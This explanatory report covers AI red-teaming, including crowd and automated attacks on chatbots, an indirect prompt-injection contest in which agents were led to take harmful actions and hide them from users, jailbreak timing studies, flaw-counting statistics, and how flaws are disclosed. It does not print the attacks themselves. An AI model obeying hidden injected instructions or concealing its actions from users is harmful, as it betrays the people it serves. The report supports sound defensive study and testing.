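Two experiments from 2022 show how human and automated red teams differ. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic hired 324 crowd workers in the United States to try to make a chatbot say harmful things. Most earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations. At each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. Seeing two replies gave the worker twice as many chances to catch a failure, and Anthropic used the choices to train a model that scores replies for harm. After each conversation, workers rated their own success from 0 to 4.

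The workers made 38,961 attacks on chatbots of three sizes, each in four versions. One had no added protection. Another was given written examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. A third produced sixteen replies to each message and kept only the two that the scoring model rated least harmful. Anthropic had trained the fourth to produce replies that the scoring model rated highly.

The trained version became harder to attack as it grew larger, but the others did not. The version that filtered its replies was the hardest to attack at every size, but it tended to achieve this by being evasive. A chatbot that avoids every sensitive subject can do well against a red team and still be of little use, so a developer also has to measure helpfulness. The written examples gave no significant protection, although they had looked effective in Anthropic's earlier tests with fixed questions.

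The number of attacks makes the exercise look broader than it was, because about 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of them. The data therefore mostly reflect those workers' ideas and habits.

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment at DeepMind that used a language model in place of human attackers. This model generated questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a classifier flagged offensive answers. In the simplest version, the attacking model generated 500,000 questions, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive answer.

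The researchers then trained the attacking model by rewarding it for every offensive answer it obtained. The most successful version drew an offensive answer more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the same word. As training made the model much better at exploiting one weakness, it became much worse at finding others. A developer that judged automated attackers only by success rate would pick this one, even though a less successful attacker with more varied questions might reveal more problems to fix.

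Human attackers also used offensive questions more often than automated attackers did. Perez and colleagues found that 36% of the questions paid human attackers had written for another project were offensive, compared with between 2.3% and 19% of the questions from their automated attackers. The automated attackers were therefore better at revealing when the chatbot would answer an innocent question offensively.

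### Current exercises

An outsider can attack an AI agent by hiding instructions in the emails or websites it reads, a method called indirect prompt injection. In late 2025, the security company Gray Swan held a three-week public contest on this threat, with $40,000 in prizes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyzed the results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Their team included staff from several developers, UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

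The contest had 41 scenarios. In each, the agent had a harmless task, such as checking for urgent emails, and the contestant tried to make it take a specific harmful action. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent also hid what it had done from the user. Contestants could choose among thirteen models, but the organizers hid the models' names so that reputation would not affect the choice.

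The 464 contestants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that contestants broke every model at least once.

For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest. The rise would have slowed if contestants had been running out of attacks that worked. But the organizers removed only exact duplicates, so a contestant could score repeatedly with small variations on one idea. The steady rise therefore shows that persistence kept working, but not that contestants kept finding new weaknesses.

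The researchers later tried a selection of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked against the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked against Opus. An attack that beats a well-defended model may therefore work on other developers' models too, but a model's resistance to attacks that beat a weaker one is little evidence that it is secure.

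Contestants had advantages that real attackers usually lack, such as seeing the agent's whole conversation beforehand. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind. They planned to repeat the contest with new scenarios and models because fixed collections of attacks soon become outdated. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists further rounds up to August 2026.

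UK AISI's experts instead measure how long it takes them to find a universal jailbreak. By the end of 2025, they had found one in every system they had tested, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But the time needed was growing. An expert took 10 minutes to get past one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to get past those of another system released six months later.

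Progress in preventing jailbreaks was uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a UK AISI researcher, reported that finding a jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. Some harmful requests needed no jailbreak. More capable models were not much harder to attack, as differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. UK AISI concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its safeguards.

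Developers report similar work in their system cards. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that internal and external testers had tried to jailbreak GPT-6 Astra and that it had then made repairs. It repeated attacks that had worked in earlier rounds and ran new ones with its latest automated attackers. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of hacking jailbreaks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

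This is a large improvement on OpenAI's own set of tests, but a real attacker may try something the tests don't cover. Even then, a classifier may still block a request that Astra accepts, because the model's refusals are only one of several layers of protection. OpenAI also compared the two models on difficult requests from human red teams and from real use. Astra handled unsafe requests better while refusing fewer harmless ones, so its gains did not come simply from being more evasive.

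### What the measures leave out

The attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed, depends on how researchers count attacks as well as on the model. Gray Swan's contestants could try an attack several times before submitting it to the judges. Dziemian and colleagues divided the successes by all attempts, which gives 3.2% for the whole contest. Dividing them by the 67,634 submissions would have given 12.8%.

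The number of tries matters even more when one success is enough. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, consider a request that succeeds 1% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is

1 − 0.99<sup>392</sup> ≈ 0.98

The same request therefore has a success rate of 1% or 98%, depending on the rule. Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a published comparison of two attack methods, which reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The comparison used the most promising of 392 answers to each request for the first method, but only one answer for the second. The gap may partly reflect the number of tries, so we can't tell from it which method works better. Testing with a single try may fairly represent a casual user, but not a criminal who can make hundreds of tries with a simple script.

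Someone also has to judge whether each attack succeeded, and in large exercises this is often another AI model. Let *a* be the true success rate, *s* the share of real successes that the judge recognizes and *f* the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the measured rate will be

*s* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)

Suppose two systems have the same true attack success rate of 50%. On system A, the judge recognizes 76% of real successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes, which gives a measured rate of 46%. On system B, those figures are 90% and 30%, which gives a measured rate of 60%. B looks much less safe than A, even though the judge is right 80% of the time on both systems.

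Attack success rates are especially hard to measure when successes are rare. If 0.5% of attacks succeed, and the judge recognizes 90% of those but wrongly counts 1% of failed attacks as successes, the measured rate will be about 1.4%. More than two thirds of the reported successes will be false alarms, so people should check them before anyone compares two well-defended models.

The requests may also be badly chosen. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities from one evaluation and judged that answering only one of them would clearly break OpenAI's policy. A model that properly answered the harmless requests would have looked unsafe.

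Expert hours are a closer measure of how much effort an attack takes, which is what a defender wants to know. But they depend on the expert, and UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. They also describe only the first successful attacker, because others can copy a published method. UK AISI's ten-minute result came from a flaw that was already public.

Testers can also measure effort in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organization FAR.AI in July 2026, estimates the cost of reliably getting a model to assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Under identical conditions, testers could do this with Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted. This is useful for comparing models, but it shows only that the last two resisted the methods the testers tried within their budget.

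Neither effort nor a success rate measures how much harm a failure could do. Severity scores are meant to, but companies define their own scales. For example, Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but the meaning of that result depends on how Anthropic defines the term. People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after it went on sale, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. Published definitions with examples would make such disputes easier to settle.

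Some disagreements would remain, because people differ on what counts as harm. Feffer and colleagues separate harms that almost everyone recognizes, such as leaking private data, from contested ones, such as hate speech. Of the 104 research papers they reviewed, 69 dealt only with contested harms. Even for chemical or biological weapons, a model that complies with a request may give a wrong or unusable answer. UK AISI warns that its jailbreak results do not measure whether the answers are correct or usable.

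Coverage is the share of relevant risks that the testers examined, but it can also mean the share of scenarios in which they succeeded at least once. In the final results, contestants succeeded at least once against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, although their success rate against it was only 0.5%. They succeeded at least once against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. These figures matter more than the average success rate to an attacker who needs only one way in.

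But testing can cover only the scenarios on the list. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticizes current exercises for concentrating on technical flaws in models. With the email assistant, the most serious flaw might be a payment page that never asks the customer to confirm. A team that tested only the model would miss this flaw. For this reason, Microsoft's red team aims to attack whole products, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025).

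### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

A list of flaws doesn't show how many remain, but comparing two separate lists can give a rough estimate. Ecologists use a similar method, capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch, release them and see what share of a later catch is marked.

Suppose team A finds 40 flaws in a model, team B finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. Team B has found 12 of team A's 40 flaws, or 30%. If it is equally good at finding all other flaws, its 30 flaws are also about 30% of the total. The estimated total is therefore

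40 × 30 / 12 = 100

Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, which leaves about 42 unseen. Chance can change this estimate considerably. An overlap of 9 flaws would have given an estimated total of 133, and an overlap of 15 a total of 80.

The method assumes that team B is no more likely to find the flaws team A found than to find any others. That is doubtful if both teams have read the same papers and try the same things. Suppose the model has 100 flaws, 50 easy to find and 50 hard. Team A finds 70% of the easy ones and team B finds 50%, but each finds only 10% of the hard ones. The table shows the average result.

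| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Found by team A | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Found by team B | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Found by both | 17.5 | 0.5 | 18 |

The teams still find 40 and 30 flaws, but now they share 18. The formula gives a total of 40 × 30 / 18, or about 67. Since the teams have found 52 different flaws, the company would expect about 15 more, but 48 remain. In the formula, a large overlap implies that few flaws are left to find, but here the overlap is large because both teams find the same easy flaws.

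Flaws that neither team could find don't affect the estimate. If the model also has fifty flaws that appear only in Swahili and no tester speaks it, the formula still gives 67. The estimate will be too high if the teams divide the work between them, because their findings will overlap less.

Attackers sometimes think alike. In the Gray Swan contest, nine people independently submitted very similar attacks. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that such similarities may arise because attackers know the same familiar methods. A company can reduce the problem by choosing teams with different backgrounds, such as chemists and professional hackers, or by comparing human testers with an automated attacker.

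The company also needs a rule for when two findings are the same flaw. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 successful attacks that differed only slightly from one another. Counting them as 63 flaws instead of one would make the model look much worse and would also change the overlap between teams. For these reasons, a capture-recapture estimate is best treated as a rough minimum when the teams are similar. If even that minimum is high, the company should keep searching.

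### Why finding nothing proves little

A confirmed flaw proves that the model can fail in that way, but a search that finds no flaws is much weaker evidence that none exist. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, lists "treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence" among the common errors in safety reasoning.

How much an empty result should reassure a company depends on the team's chance of finding a flaw that exists. Suppose that, before the test, the company thinks there is an 80% chance that its model has a serious flaw. It hires a team that would find such a flaw half the time, and the team finds nothing. The chance that the flaw exists is now

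(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 0.67

The company should still believe that the flaw probably exists. If a team that would find it 95% of the time found nothing, the chance that it exists would drop to about 17%. A company can test its testers by having them attack an older model whose flaws it already knows. If they miss half of those flaws, their finding none in the new model is only weak evidence that it has none.

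The amount of testing also limits what a red-team result can show. The 3/n rule for clean pilots applies to hours of testing too, if every hour has the same small chance of success. Outside testers spent 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, but the true rate could still be as high as one every 333 hours on average. If the public then spent 10,000 equally skilled hours on the model, it might find as many as 30. Most users are less skilled than paid testers, but some attackers may be more skilled, and attackers can learn from each other.

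Automated attackers can make far more attempts, but the same limit applies. Perez and colleagues noted that finding no harmful answers is evidence of low risk only for the kinds of question tested. If a model rarely fails on half a million questions in English, that is little evidence of how it will respond in Swahili.

Positive findings also need care, because the judge may be mistaken, or an attack may work once and fail when repeated. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks did not always work again, even on the model they had originally beaten. A company should therefore repeat an attack before calling it a confirmed flaw, but an attack that works only one time in fifty is still a real flaw, since an attacker can repeat it too.

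### The charge of security theater

Feffer and colleagues accept that red teams find real problems. In all six exercises, testers revealed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. But Feffer and colleagues object to how companies and governments use the practice. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned red-teaming eight times but did not specify who should do it, which risks they should look for or what should happen to the results. They argue that when developers offer such a vague activity as the answer to every safety concern, it "verges on security theater" because it reassures regulators and the public without giving them a concrete solution.

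The evidence for this comes from what companies published. Specific examples of harmful behavior were available for only three of the six exercises, and no company disclosed the full cost. Reports often gave too little detail about repairs for outsiders to tell whether the company had fixed the problems. Companies were also slow to act on academic findings. In one of the rare cases where OpenAI responded, researchers told it that ChatGPT could reveal its training data and published the finding 90 days later. OpenAI changed the product only after they published.

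In the companies' defense, the exercises date from the early years of the practice, and companies may have done more than they disclosed, as Feffer and colleagues acknowledge. Red-teaming that leads a company to close a dangerous gap is also useful even if the launch goes ahead on time, and releasing the repaired model can be the right decision. But outsiders can accept this defense only if they can see what the company repaired, and that information was often missing.

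Companies could answer most of the criticism by publishing four things. The first is the scope, including the version tested, the threat model and the risks nobody examined. The second is a budget of hours, attempts and money, fixed in advance so that the company cannot stop as soon as the results look good. The third is the results, including unfixed failures, though companies can withhold details that would help attackers. The fourth is the results of retests, preferably done by people who did not make the fixes. Feffer and colleagues recommend similar disclosures, and also want companies to judge each exercise by goals they set beforehand.

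Current exercises only partly meet these conditions. Gray Swan's contest had defined scenarios, a fixed period and published results for thirteen named models, but later rounds use new scenarios, so they do not show whether developers fixed the old flaws. UK AISI reports how many hours its experts needed but does not name the two systems in its main comparison, so customers cannot use the result to choose between them. OpenAI tests its new models against old attacks but chooses the attacks itself.

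Publishing all this would not answer the charge that red-teaming has no influence on the release decision. Even a thorough exercise has none if no result could have delayed the launch. Anthropic's handling of its Mythos models suggests that tests can affect a release, but without a criterion set in advance it is only a partial counterexample. A developer that wants to show its red team can stop a launch needs to state before testing begins which result would do so.

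## Reporting flaws in AI models to their developers

Red teams mostly work under contract, but once a model is on sale, people who have no agreement with the developer also find flaws. The developer can fix only the flaws it learns about. Software companies have handled reports from outsiders for about thirty years through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. AI developers have adopted parts of this practice, but mainly for security holes in their software. People who find a flaw in a model's behavior often have no clear place to report it.

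### One report from discovery to publication

Suppose a researcher gives Larch, a fictional AI assistant, a link to a web page that does not exist and asks for a summary. Larch should reply that it cannot open the page, but it writes a convincing summary instead.

To find out whether this was a one-time error, the researcher wants to use a script to send Larch 200 dead links. This may break the developer's terms of service. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel point out that such terms may prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection". A developer that reads these clauses broadly could close the researcher's account or even sue, so the researcher needs permission to test, ideally from a published policy.

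The next problem is where to send the report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve reporting systems from developers, security agencies, incident databases and other organizations. Their forms ranged from seven to 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting routes, or which flaws these covered.

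During triage, company staff try to reproduce the behavior, decide whether it counts as a flaw and judge how urgent it is. They need to know the exact version of Larch and whether the researcher used the website, the API or another company's product, because Larch may behave differently in each. But most forms have a standard field only for the model's name.

The company might repair the flaw by retraining Larch or adding a check that blocks a summary when no page has loaded. It should then test the 200 links again on the repaired version and later ones, because retraining can bring an old flaw back.

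The researcher has tried the same links on two rival assistants, and one of them also invents summaries. Its developer should be told too, and the researcher is usually the one who has to do it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.

Finally, the researcher publishes the finding after the developer fixes the flaw or a deadline passes. The researchers who got ChatGPT to reveal its training data waited 90 days. The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sets a usual limit of 60 days for security vulnerabilities in public systems, including universal jailbreaks. For most other misbehavior, Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer at all. Publishing Larch's flaw early could help customers choose a better assistant and would be of little use to criminals.

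### Why software disclosure fits models badly

A software vulnerability is usually a specific mistake in the code. One working demonstration proves it exists, and an engineer can fix it without changing much else. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) explains why flaws in models are different.

People expect a model to make some mistakes, so a report that a spam filter missed one email is of little use to its developer. Even reports of thousands of missed emails may lead the developer only to update the training data. A report of an easy way to get past the filter every time is much more useful. Some failures are unacceptable even once, so the developer has to weigh how often a behavior occurs against how bad it is.

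Developers also can't usually remove one bad behavior by itself, since retraining changes many others and filters leave gaps. According to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), Google gave this as a reason for rejecting reports of jailbreaks, saying that fully preventing them "may be completely infeasible". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Both claims can be true, because a developer may never stop every jailbreak but can still use a report to stop one kind.

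Flaws in one model often appear in others with similar training data or designs. Software companies have a similar problem when many products share a faulty component, but they can often look up which products contain it. Nobody has a complete list of the products that would share an AI model's flaw. If a researcher publishes a flaw as soon as one developer has fixed it, attackers may use it against companies that have not heard of it.

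Many flaws are not security breaches. The organization that catalogs software vulnerabilities defines them by their damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability. Larch's invented summaries don't leak data or crash anything, and neither does a hiring model that ranks women lower than equally qualified men. Reports of these flaws are also easier to dispute. A reporter can pick only the worst examples, and a developer can reject a sound report by citing statistics that no outsider can check.

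### Two designs for model flaws

Cattell and colleagues propose a process called Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, in which a flaw is unexpected behavior outside the model's stated intent and scope. The developer states both beforehand in a model card, a document that describes the model. The intent is what the system is for, preferably with measurable targets. For example, the maker of a malware detector might promise that it will flag no more than one harmless file in 1,000. The scope lists known problems that the developer will not or cannot fix within the next year.

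A reporter submits sample inputs and outputs and explains how they contradict the card. The developer checks whether the samples support the claim, and then whether the behavior violates the card. It may reject the report or ask for more data. The reporter can appeal a rejection to a panel of independent adjudicators, who may examine confidential company data without showing it to the reporter. If the developer accepts the flaw, an automatic system keeps the samples and reruns them on later versions of the model.

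Developers write their own cards, so a company that promises little has few reportable flaws. Cattell and colleagues propose a "common use" clause to address this. If enough people used Larch to summarize web pages, that use would be in scope even if the card never mentioned it. But companies would at first identify the common uses themselves, so they would keep much of the same discretion.

Organizers tried the process at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024. Participants received model cards and submitted statistical evidence of flaws, and an independent panel settled disputes. The trial showed that the process can work at an organized event, but it is less clear whether a company would accept a ruling that delayed a profitable product.

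*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader proposal. Researchers would use a standard flaw report, and developers would pay bounties for flaws and offer a safe harbor to people who test in good faith. A Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to every affected party, including model developers, app makers and government agencies. For sensitive flaws, the center would also set a publication date and handle requests for more time.

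Cattell and colleagues' panel would help a researcher whose report the developer had wrongly rejected, while the coordination center would help when a flaw affects several companies. Both would still depend on developers' willingness to fix the flaws reported to them.

Ghosh, who worked on both proposals, and Longpre then helped lead the development of FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool released in July 2026. A reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool blocks the report and directs the person to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. Other reporters must fill in six fields and can complete up to thirty, a compromise between researchers, who wanted a short form, and companies,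 which wanted details.

FLARE-AI can send one report to several developers, agencies and databases, but at launch it delivered reports only to a few organizations that had agreed to receive them (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). Reports can go to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has coordinated software disclosures since 1988. According to Carnegie Mellon University, which runs CERT/CC, experts there review each report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. There is no evidence yet on whether FLARE-AI leads to more or faster repairs.

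### What a completed report contains

The table shows what the researcher might send about Larch. It combines fields from the 2025 proposal and FLARE-AI, and all the entries are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Larch 3.1, on the company's website, with a free account |
| Dates of testing | March 3 and 4, 2026 |
| Behavior | Larch invents a summary of a web page that does not exist |
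| Expected behavior | Larch tells the user that it cannot open the page, as its model card promises |
| How to reproduce it | Start a new conversation, paste one link from the attached list and ask for a summary |
| Frequency | 46 of 200 links (23%) |
| Harm so far | None known |
| Possible malicious use | Unlikely |
| Other systems | One rival assistant failed on 31 of the same 200 links, and another on none |
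| Plans for publication | After a repair, or in 60 days |

The frequency is the main difference from an ordinary software report. With 200 independent tests, the 95% range around the measured rate is approximately

0.23 ± 1.96 × √(0.23 × 0.77 / 200) ≈ 0.23 ± 0.06

The true rate is therefore probably between 17% and 29%. The company can use this range to judge whether a repair has worked. If Larch fails on 40 links after the change instead of 46, chance alone could explain the improvement. If it fails on none, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5% under the 3/n rule.

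The researcher also has to explain how the links were chosen. If they were the worst 200 out of 2,000, the 23% would greatly exaggerate the problem.

### What developers accept and pay for

Piao and colleagues studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products, as they stood in 2025. They found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities and 40% paid rewards for reports. Only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

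Those companies accepted reports of flaws that resemble ordinary security problems much more readily than reports of bad behavior by the model. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorized access to data accepted reports of it, and nine of ten accepted reports of ways to copy a model. But only three of eleven accepted jailbreaks, and only one of seven accepted hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The companies most often excluded AI flaws because a report showed too little impact or because the model was working as expected.

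The large developers differ considerably. The next table draws on Barton-Cooper and Gleave's August 2026 account and the terms in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*.

| Developer | Route for reporting jailbreaks | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biological threats | Bounty of up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak | Application and secrecy agreement |
| Anthropic, hacking | Unpaid program for Fable 5 | Open to anyone, with no secrecy agreement; reporters coordinate the publication date with Anthropic |
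| OpenAI, biological, chemical and similar threats | Bounty | Application and secrecy agreement |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form | No promise of action |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Email address | Bounty program excludes model behavior |
| Meta | No dedicated route | Disclosure program excludes jailbreaks |

A detailed disclosure policy can still exclude most model misbehavior. Piao and colleagues count Google and Meta among the companies that most actively support AI vulnerability reports, because both explain which reports they accept and why. But neither company accepts reports of jailbreaks through its disclosure program.

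Most of the money also goes to software security. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI raised its maximum reward for an exceptional software vulnerability to $172,000, including bonuses. That is almost five times Anthropic's maximum for a universal jailbreak, though the two rewards are for different kinds of flaws.

### What a safe harbor can promise

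A researcher who tests a model without a contract risks being sued or losing their account. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programs for others, introduced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor to reduce the legal risk. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that companies adopting it promise not to take legal action over good-faith AI research and to support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorized work. The framework extends an earlier one, which covered security research, to research on AI safety and unexpected model behavior.

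But a company can make promises only about its own conduct. If Larch revealed a stranger's medical records during a test, the stranger could still sue the researcher, though the company's support might help the researcher's defense.

A company also cannot promise that prosecutors won't bring charges. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, for good-faith security research. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that this policy does not necessarily apply to all AI research. A test for racial bias, for example, may not count as security research. A company's permission could help show that a researcher had authorized access, but it cannot give the researcher a legal right to possess illegal material.

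The conditions of a safe harbor also matter. Anthropic's disclosure policy for its information systems allows researchers to do only what is "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists. This is sensible for a customer database, where one look can confirm the vulnerability, but the same rule applied to a model could leave a researcher unsure whether 200 tests were too many. Longpre and colleagues also want protection from account bans, because a researcher without an account cannot check whether a fix works.

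Piao and colleagues found safe harbor clauses, which give researchers some legal protection, in 67% of company policies that mentioned AI but in only 18% of the others. Lawmakers could give researchers protection that no company can, but they have been slow to do so. In *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, Disclose.io (2026) found no safe harbor for AI-assisted security research in any of ten state bills on frontier AI.

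### The dispute over secrecy and grading

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the current system fails even people who want to report privately. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of liability may discourage replies, since a record of a known risk could help someone sue the company later. One unanswered email isn't enough to establish the motive, since an understaffed safety team would explain it equally well.

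The paid programs get developers' attention but require secrecy. Participants in Anthropic's program may say that it exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to disclose any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has already fixed. OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, answers and findings. Researchers whose jailbreak also works on a competitor's model may therefore be unsure whether they can legally warn the competitor.

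Developers have a good reason for some of this secrecy. Anyone who reads about a working jailbreak can use it until the developer blocks it, and details of the safeguards could help attackers find the next one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that publishing a jailbreak before it is fixed is dangerous. Even after the fix, the jailbreak's exact wording may work on another company's model, or on a published copy of the model that nobody can withdraw.

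This is a strong case for withholding the exact prompts and dangerous answers, but a much weaker one for hiding that a serious flaw existed or how long the developer took to fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers describe their findings in general terms after a repair or a deadline, and warn governments and other affected developers sooner. Anthropic already allows much of this for hacking jailbreaks. It could argue that biological weapons call for more caution, but that would not explain why its agreement covers even the existence of a repaired flaw.

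Developers also decide how serious a reported flaw is and, in the bounty programs, how much to pay for it. Anthropic grades biological jailbreaks by an internal rubric and at its sole discretion. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that companies have a reason to give low grades, because a successful jailbreak damages their reputation.

The dispute over Fable 5 showed that the grade given to a reported flaw can have large consequences. The US government restricted the model because of Amazon's report, while Anthropic considered the reported behavior a borderline case. The report demonstrated one attack, which even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce.

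After that dispute, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Graders score how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily attackers can find it. A jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero on the last point. Any jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets an overall grade of zero.

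The grade therefore depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw that month would have been serious, but the same result today would score zero because every security scanner can detect it.

A published scale lets outsiders see how a company reached its grade and dispute particular scores. Anthropic's draft lets graders raise the calculated level but not lower it. But the company still chooses the scores that go into the calculation, so a researcher who disagrees needs someone independent to appeal to. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose outside experts for this role, and eventually an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, notify every affected developer and publish how long repairs take. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models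 for developers and governments, so both critics know the problem from experience but also have a stake in how companies treat outside testers.

Formal standards have begun to require ways to report flaws, but mainly security flaws. A European standard published in late 2025, ETSI EN 304 223, requires organizations that follow it to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy for their AI systems. In *Europe's New AI Security Standard*, Woolslayer, a lawyer at HackerOne, notes that the standard is not itself a legal requirement but expects it to influence regulators and buyers. A company that followed the standard could still decide that Larch's invented summaries are not a security problem, leaving the researcher with nowhere to send the report.

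## Disclosing flaws that AI finds in other people's software

AI developers send vulnerability reports as well as receive them. When a model finds a security flaw in someone else's software, its developer has to warn the maintainers without alerting attackers. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure suits these flaws better than it suits flaws in models, but it developed when finding a serious flaw took experts a long time. Models now find flaws much faster than people can check and fix them.

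### From a candidate to a published flaw

Suppose a Claude model reads the code of Heron, a fictional free image viewer, and concludes that a damaged file could let a stranger take control of the computer. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) calls this a candidate, meaning a crash or suspected vulnerability that nobody has checked yet.

Anthropic sends many of the candidate flaws it finds to one of six outside security firms. The firm tries to reproduce the problem, judges whether it is real and how severe it is, and writes a report. Heron's maintainers, who may be volunteers, receive the report privately, with a suggested repair if Anthropic has one. They write a patch and release a corrected version. Anthropic waits before publishing the full technical details, because they would help attackers target users who have not yet installed the new version.

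Anthropic also keeps a public ledger with a hash for each finding that it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a short code computed from the finding's details, and nobody can work out the details from it. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company has not changed them since posting it.

Without a disclosure deadline, a company that did not want to pay for a repair could leave its users exposed indefinitely. If the finder will publish on a fixed date anyway, the company has a reason to act, and users at least learn of the danger. But publishing an unpatched flaw also tells attackers about it, so the deadline should give a diligent maintainer enough time to fix the flaw but end before someone else is likely to find it.

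### Two policies on when to publish

OpenAI decided against a fixed deadline. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), OpenAI explained that it expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might need more time and closer work with maintainers. Anthropic started with the customary 90 days, but its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on November 16, announced much shorter deadlines for reports sent on or after January 1, 2027. The table compares these deadlines with the rules in OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025).

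| | OpenAI | Anthropic, until the end of 2026 | Anthropic, from January 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for publication | None | 90 days | 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest |
| Attackers already use the flaw | May publish | 7 days | 7 days |
| The maintainer does not reply | May publish or tell the authorities | Goes to an outside coordinator after 30 days | Goes to an outside coordinator after 15 days |
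| Wait between a patch and full details | None stated | 45 days | 30 days |

OpenAI may also publish if it thinks a maintainer has not acted diligently. It is more patient with maintainers than Anthropic is, but users get less assurance because OpenAI alone decides when it has waited long enough. OpenAI has a security engineer review every report that an automated system produces.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* also allows exceptions to its deadlines. A maintainer who is making progress can get 14 more days, or 7 more if attackers are already using the flaw. Anthropic will agree on longer timelines for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure, and for flaws that cannot be fixed without changing an internet standard. The new deadlines do not cover findings that no human has reviewed.

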